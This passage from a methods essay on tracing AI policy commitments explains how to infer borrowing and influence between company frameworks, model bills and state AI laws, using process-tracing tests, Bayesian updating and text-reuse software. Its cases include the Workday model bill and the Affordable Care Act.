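A city may also have no sheet to release. Johnson and colleagues interviewed employees in seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that cities often acquire AI outside the conventional purchasing process, for example because a tool is free or costs too little to require competing bids. Someone who searched only a city's tenders would miss these tools and might wrongly conclude that the city had no AI to govern. As with the standards committee, the researchers learned from interviews which records would be missing.

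Tenders, contracts and court filings each show a different part of a purchase. A tender shows what the buyer wanted before negotiations began. If it requires a safety test and the signed contract doesn't, someone dropped the requirement in between, though neither document has to explain why. A contract shows what the parties agreed to, if the public can get an unredacted copy. It can't show whether anyone ran the test, so a tracer would also request test reports, payment records and any notices of failure.

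Court filings are the best of the three for learning why the parties disagreed, because each side has to give reasons. But both sides are arguing to win, and most purchases never lead to a lawsuit, so a researcher who relied on filings would learn a lot about Anthropic and very little about companies that accepted the government's terms without complaint.

### Delay, refusal and unseen progress

To outsiders, a stalled commitment usually looks like a missing document. An AI company waiting for a European standard finds no citation of it in the Official Journal, and a citizen who wants limits on military AI finds no clause limiting it in a published contract. The absence may be due to delay, refusal or progress that outsiders can't see.

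A delay shows up as a missed deadline. The European standards are late by the Commission's own schedule, and both the Commission and the standards bodies say they still want to finish them. The best evidence is a series of dated work plans, because a tracer can compare them to see whether the remaining work is shrinking or the finishing date just keeps moving. If a project has missed three deadlines and its draft has hardly changed, the stated intention to finish deserves less trust.

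To show that a commitment was refused, a researcher has to identify someone who had the power to accept it and decided not to. The Pentagon had that power over its own contracts, and the Commission had it when it rejected the international management standard. Silence is much weaker evidence, because the commitment may never have reached anyone who could refuse it.

Progress that outsiders can't see is easily mistaken for failure. In February 2025, an outsider would have seen no finished standards, although officials were reading and commenting on drafts of all of them. A committee member could have said that the drafts existed, but confidentiality rules might have prevented her from showing one. In the European process, national bodies must open the draft to public comment before they vote, so a tracer can wait for that date before deciding that nothing has happened. Purchase negotiations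 often have no such stage, and the public may see nothing until the contract is signed, or may never see the contract.

These explanations can overlap. The expert who spends three hours on a paragraph may be delaying a standard because he wants to reject it, while the rest of the group makes progress on the next page. His employer, his earlier comments and the accounts of several people in the room would help show his motive. If this evidence conflicts, the researcher should report that the standard was late and say that his motive is unclear.

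## Whether a trail of documents can show influence

When the same clause appears in two documents, a document tracer can usually establish which came first. Showing that the writers of the second took the clause from the first is much harder. In early 2024, legislators in six US states introduced bills on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring, and all six contained nearly the same sentence limiting the rules to tools designed to be "the controlling factor" in an important decision. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* reports that the sentence matched a confidential model bill from Workday, a company that sells software for managing staff. Critics called the sentence a loophole because an employer could avoid the rules by denying that its software was the controlling factor.

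Six state bills containing Workday's text would look the same whether the company persuaded legislators in each state separately or one legislator used its text and the other five copied him. Workday had a lot of influence in the first case, but may have needed to persuade only one person in the second.

### Four explanations for a shared clause

The simplest explanation for similarities between documents is direct borrowing. James Maroney, the Connecticut senator working on his state's bill, told The Record that he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model bill. Legislators also copy each other's laws. According to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, Massachusetts bill S. 2630 reproduces the text California adopted for frontier AI.

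Two documents can also resemble each other because both drew on a third. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the advice on AI that education departments in 35 states and Puerto Rico published for schools. Wyoming's guidance repeats a template from TeachAI, a nonprofit, word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted the same template. Someone who compared only West Virginia's guidance with Utah's could easily conclude that one state had copied the other. The states cite each other 61 times, but a state acknowledges taking something specific in only eight cases.

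Sometimes the same people work on two documents in a trail. The education departments often cite TeachAI, Code.org and Digital Promise. Code.org helped launch TeachAI, and all three wrote TeachAI's toolkit together, so a tracer who counted them as three independent authorities would overestimate how widely experts agree.

Drafters may write the same clause independently. This is most plausible when the wording is short or conventional. For example, many American bills protect whistleblowers or require an agency to write a report, so finding both provisions in two AI laws is weak evidence that one influenced the other.

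These explanations can be true together. Clyde Shavers, a Washington state legislator, said he had worked on his bill with Workday and other technology companies. He had also spoken to a California legislator whose bill had Workday's support. The wording of his bill could have come from the company, from California or from both, and he might not remember which.

### Tests for a claim of influence

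Political scientists use process tracing to decide between explanations of a single event. They work out what evidence they would expect to find if each explanation were true, then look for it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four kinds of test, which differ in how much passing strengthens a claim and how much failing weakens it. The table applies them to the claim that the drafters of a law borrowed a clause from a company's policy.

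| Test | Example | If the claim passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The law and the policy have an unusual phrase in common | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely |
| Hoop | The drafters could have seen the policy before they wrote the clause | Still possible | Eliminated |
| Smoking gun | A drafting note names the policy as the source | Confirmed | Somewhat less likely |
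| Doubly decisive | A complete drafting file records that the clause came from the policy and nowhere else | Confirmed, and its rivals eliminated | Eliminated |

Collier illustrates the tests with a Sherlock Holmes story, "Silver Blaze", in which someone drugs a stable boy by hiding opium in his curry. Only someone in the horse trainer's household could have arranged for curry that evening, so a suspicious stranger fails a hoop test and Holmes can stop considering him. The clue that the dog did nothing in the night is only a straw in the wind, because it suggests that the dog knew the visitor but doesn't identify him.

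Dates provide the easiest hoop tests. Legislators had introduced all six bills by 15 February 2024. A Workday executive presented the company's ideas to a working group of legislators from several states, which Maroney had convened, on 1 March, so the presentation can't be how the sentence got into the bills. Members of the group may have exchanged drafts earlier, however.

Maroney's statement is close to conclusive evidence of influence in Connecticut. Workday said that it had not lobbied on AI governance in Rhode Island or Illinois. Even if that is true, the text could still have originated with Workday, because legislators there could have got it from a colleague in another state.

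Researchers can disagree about which test a piece of evidence provides. A shared phrase is a straw in the wind if other drafters might have used it, but nearly a smoking gun if it repeats an odd spelling mistake. In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends newer methods that use probabilities to treat the strength of evidence as a matter of degree.

### A worked example

Suppose a phrase from a company's safety framework turns up in a state law, and a researcher wants to know whether the drafters borrowed it. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. She can update her estimate with Bayes' rule:

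odds of borrowing after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the drafters borrowed ÷ probability if they didn't)

The researcher starts from even odds, or 50%. She judges that the shared phrase is four times as likely to appear if the drafters borrowed it as if they did not. This raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. She then finds a drafting note that names the framework, which she considers thirty times as likely if they borrowed the phrase. The odds become 120 to 1, or about 99%.

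Suppose she starts from even odds, searches the drafting file, and finds no record of borrowing. Drafters don't always record their sources, so she thinks the chance of finding nothing is 0.4 if they borrowed. If they didn't, she puts the chance at 0.95, since a misleading note could still exist. Her estimate falls to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.95), or about 30%. If she had already seen the shared phrase, the failed search would lower her estimate from 80% to about 63%.

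Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance of borrowing would raise that to 31% after seeing the phrase and 93% after seeing the note. Strong evidence can therefore bring people who started far apart close to agreement, but a shared phrase usually can't.

The calculation is only as accurate as the ratios. The "didn't borrow" possibility includes a common source, shared authors and independent invention. If the company and the legislature probably both used the same template, the phrase would be almost as likely to appear without direct borrowing, so finding it should barely change her estimate. The two pieces of evidence also need to be separate. If an aide wrote the note months later because he had noticed the phrase and assumed the drafters copied it, multiplying by thirty would count the phrase twice.

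The meaning of a failed search depends on where the researcher looked. Finding nothing in a legislature's full drafting files is some evidence that the clause was not borrowed. If a company releases no drafts, the search will fail whether or not anyone borrowed the clause, so the researcher should keep her earlier estimate of how likely borrowing was.

### Searching thousands of bills at once

People can't find every shared passage in thousands of documents by reading them, so researchers use software to detect text reuse. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) used it to find the origins of the Affordable Care Act, the American health care law of 2010. They collected all 28,891 published versions of the bills introduced in the Congress that passed the law and split them into 119,704 sections.

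Comparing every section with every other would have required 7.2 billion comparisons. The researchers first kept only pairs that shared at least five ten-word sequences, which left 1.6 million. They then applied an algorithm that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. It adds points for matching characters and subtracts points for mismatches and gaps, so it can still match a passage after small edits.

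Annotators read 3,400 of the matches to judge which ones contained the same policy idea. Only about 16% did, and many of the rest were standard legal language. After the researchers trained the software to filter out much of this language, it found 97.3% of the shared ideas in tests, but about a third of the matches it reported were wrong. The annotators also chose their sample from matches the software had already found, so the 97.3% leaves out any idea that a drafter had reworded too thoroughly for the software to detect.

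In the Affordable Care Act, 312 of the 432 substantive sections matched sections of 204 earlier bills, and only four of those bills became law. About a quarter of the 204 bills had Republican sponsors, although every Republican in Congress opposed the act. A historian who followed only the bill that passed would have missed nearly all of this history, because the Senate inserted the health care text into a six-page bill about mortgages for service members.

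Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge that text reuse "cannot establish causality". For most laws, an early version is public for months, so other legislators may copy from the eventual law instead of contributing to it. The Affordable Care Act was easier to trace because the mortgage bill that became the Act had contained no health care text to copy. The researchers still needed other evidence for particular claims. For example, their software matched a section on breaks for breastfeeding employees to an earlier bill by Representative Carolyn Maloney, and her website confirmed that the provision came from her bill.

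Even a nearly perfect match doesn't show where the text came from. Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)* matched a 2015 Wisconsin abortion bill with a 2012 Louisiana bill that differed mainly in spelling and formatting. Wisconsin's drafters almost certainly didn't write the same text independently, but they could have copied Louisiana's bill, or both states could have used a campaign group's template.

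### Copying in AI bills

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) used text reuse detection to compare 1,804 AI bills with three model bills, including Workday's. The bills were introduced in Congress and the states between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. The researchers, from Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union, called a bill highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences had a match in the bill that was at least 80% alike, ignoring sentences shorter than ten words.

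The researchers' software mostly reproduced The Record's list of bills similar to Workday's and added one from Oklahoma. But Connecticut's bill fell below the threshold, even though its senator, Maroney, had said that Workday sent him the model, so the software missed the case with some of the best evidence of contact. This may be because the researchers used only the latest version of each bill. Maroney had said that his was still changing, so later edits could have removed Workday's language. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a short summary of the research, doesn't mention the exception, so someone who read only the summary might think that the software had confirmed all six cases.

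The ten-sentence threshold suits a search for bills copied in bulk, but it would exclude a bill that took only the sentence about "the controlling factor" from Workday's model, even though that sentence could decide which employers have to obey the law. The software can also match sentences that differ in an important way. A sentence with "will not deploy" can be more than 80% similar to one with "will consider not deploying", although the first is a much stronger commitment.

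Dates can also make the direction of influence unclear. Pham and colleagues found several bills from 2023 that resembled a model bill by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group. The committee didn't release its model until December of that year, so some of the bills may have come first. If so, the committee might have borrowed from them, or they might all have used an older text.

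### When somebody rewords the idea

Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, write that existing methods handle reordering and paraphrase poorly, although both are common in legal writing. They had people label how the subsections in 4,721 pairs from bills were related, then trained a model on the labelled pairs to recognise similarities beyond copied words.

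In the sequence of threshold clauses from company policies to laws, Anthropic's first policy promised to "pause the scaling", and companies that sign the EU code "will only proceed" if they judge the risks acceptable. These duties are similar, but a search for ten-word sequences would not connect the two phrases.

Memon and colleagues used both approaches on the school guidance. They counted 6,239 overlapping ten-word phrases, then used a language model to compare sentences by meaning and found 88 that were almost identical. Their similarity cut-off of 0.98 out of 1 was so strict that it probably excluded most paraphrases.

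A looser cut-off would find more reworded ideas, but the evidence would be weaker. Two people can easily have the same idea, but they are much less likely to express it in the same unusual sentence. A match in meaning might therefore be only slightly more likely with borrowing than without it. Software that detects paraphrases can suggest where to look, but a tracer would then need drafts, notes or interviews to show that one text influenced the other.

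### Commitments that left no trail

Critics of document tracing can object that a researcher who follows links will find only the commitments that later documents adopted. Suppose AI companies make 40 commitments and legislators put six of them into a law. A researcher who works backwards from the law will find that all six began as company commitments. She might conclude that such commitments tend to become law, although 34 of the 40 did not.

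The best reply is to start from a full list. Wilkerson and colleagues collected every bill, whether or not it passed, and Casper and his co-authors started from evaluators' findings. Someone studying safety commitments could list every commitment in the Seoul text and in the frameworks companies published that year, then check two years later whether anyone had copied, weakened or withdrawn each one. If the list were too long to trace in full, she could trace a random sample from each group, including the group where nothing seemed to have happened.

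Starting from the original document also reveals omissions that a reader could not notice from the later document alone. The AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress, follows the Lawyers' Committee's model almost sentence by sentence, but Pham and colleagues found that it leaves out the model's section on data security.

A full list won't include promises companies made in private, and researchers may disagree about whether a sentence with three verbs is one commitment or three. A commitment may also seem to stall because the researcher failed to recognise it when it was reworded. But these errors are easier to correct if she publishes the list, because others can point out what she missed.

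### Writing for the people who grade

Companies know that outsiders will score their policies, and they can use published criteria, such as those of Stelling and colleagues, to work out which sentences would raise their scores. If those sentences appear in a company's next framework, a tracer may be able to show that the criteria influenced the document, but not that they influenced the company's staff.

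Grading can weaken a document as evidence. Suppose that, before graders award marks for mentioning an insider-threat programme, half of the companies with one mention it in their policies and a tenth of the companies without one claim to have it. Reading about such a programme would then raise the probability that it exists from 50% to 83%. Once graders award marks, the proportions might rise to 90% and 60%, and the same sentence would raise the probability from 50% to only 60%.

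One response is to compare documents written for different readers. For example, OpenAI's model reports leave out the risk tiers it promised. This is a good reason to doubt that the framework OpenAI wrote for California guided its staff, though it doesn't prove that the company ignored the framework.

Statements that make a company look worse also deserve more weight than statements that help it. When Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit" to following its own recommendations unilaterally, it invited criticism that a vaguer sentence might have avoided. Internal test records and emails are usually stronger evidence, though people who expect a lawsuit may write those carefully too.

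### When companies help to define compliance

Organisations write policies to obey the law, but Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger (1999) argued in *The endogeneity of legal regulation* that they also help to determine what the law means, so influence can run in both directions. Their example was the grievance procedure, which lets employees complain within the company about unfair treatment.

American law banned discrimination at work in 1964 without specifying everything employers had to do to comply. Employers and personnel specialists promoted grievance procedures, which resembled small courts, as a sensible response. When employees sued, employers' lawyers cited these procedures in their defence. Judges gradually gave them more weight, and in 1998 the Supreme Court made them relevant to a defence in some harassment cases. By setting up the procedures, employers had helped decide what counted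 as obeying the law.

Something similar may be happening with frontier AI. In SB 53, California legislators remarked that safety frameworks were already an industry best practice. This is nearly conclusive evidence that the general idea of requiring them drew on industry practice, but it doesn't identify the source of any particular clause. It also doesn't show that the companies captured the legislature, since copying a practice that already works can be a sensible way to write a law.

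Recording dates helps a tracer notice when the company's text came first. But companies sometimes write rules because they expect a law. Memon and colleagues point out that organisations often comply before enforcement begins because they expect it. The company's policy would then be the older document, even though the prospect of the law caused it.

The influence Edelman and her colleagues described came mostly after the law had passed, so a tracer should follow a statute into enforcement. OpenAI's response to its alleged breach of SB 53 is a good case to follow. If California's Attorney General accepted the company's defence that its older framework was enough, and published the reasons, other companies could cite the decision and rely on their own older frameworks. OpenAI would then have helped to decide what SB 53 requires without any change to the law's wording.
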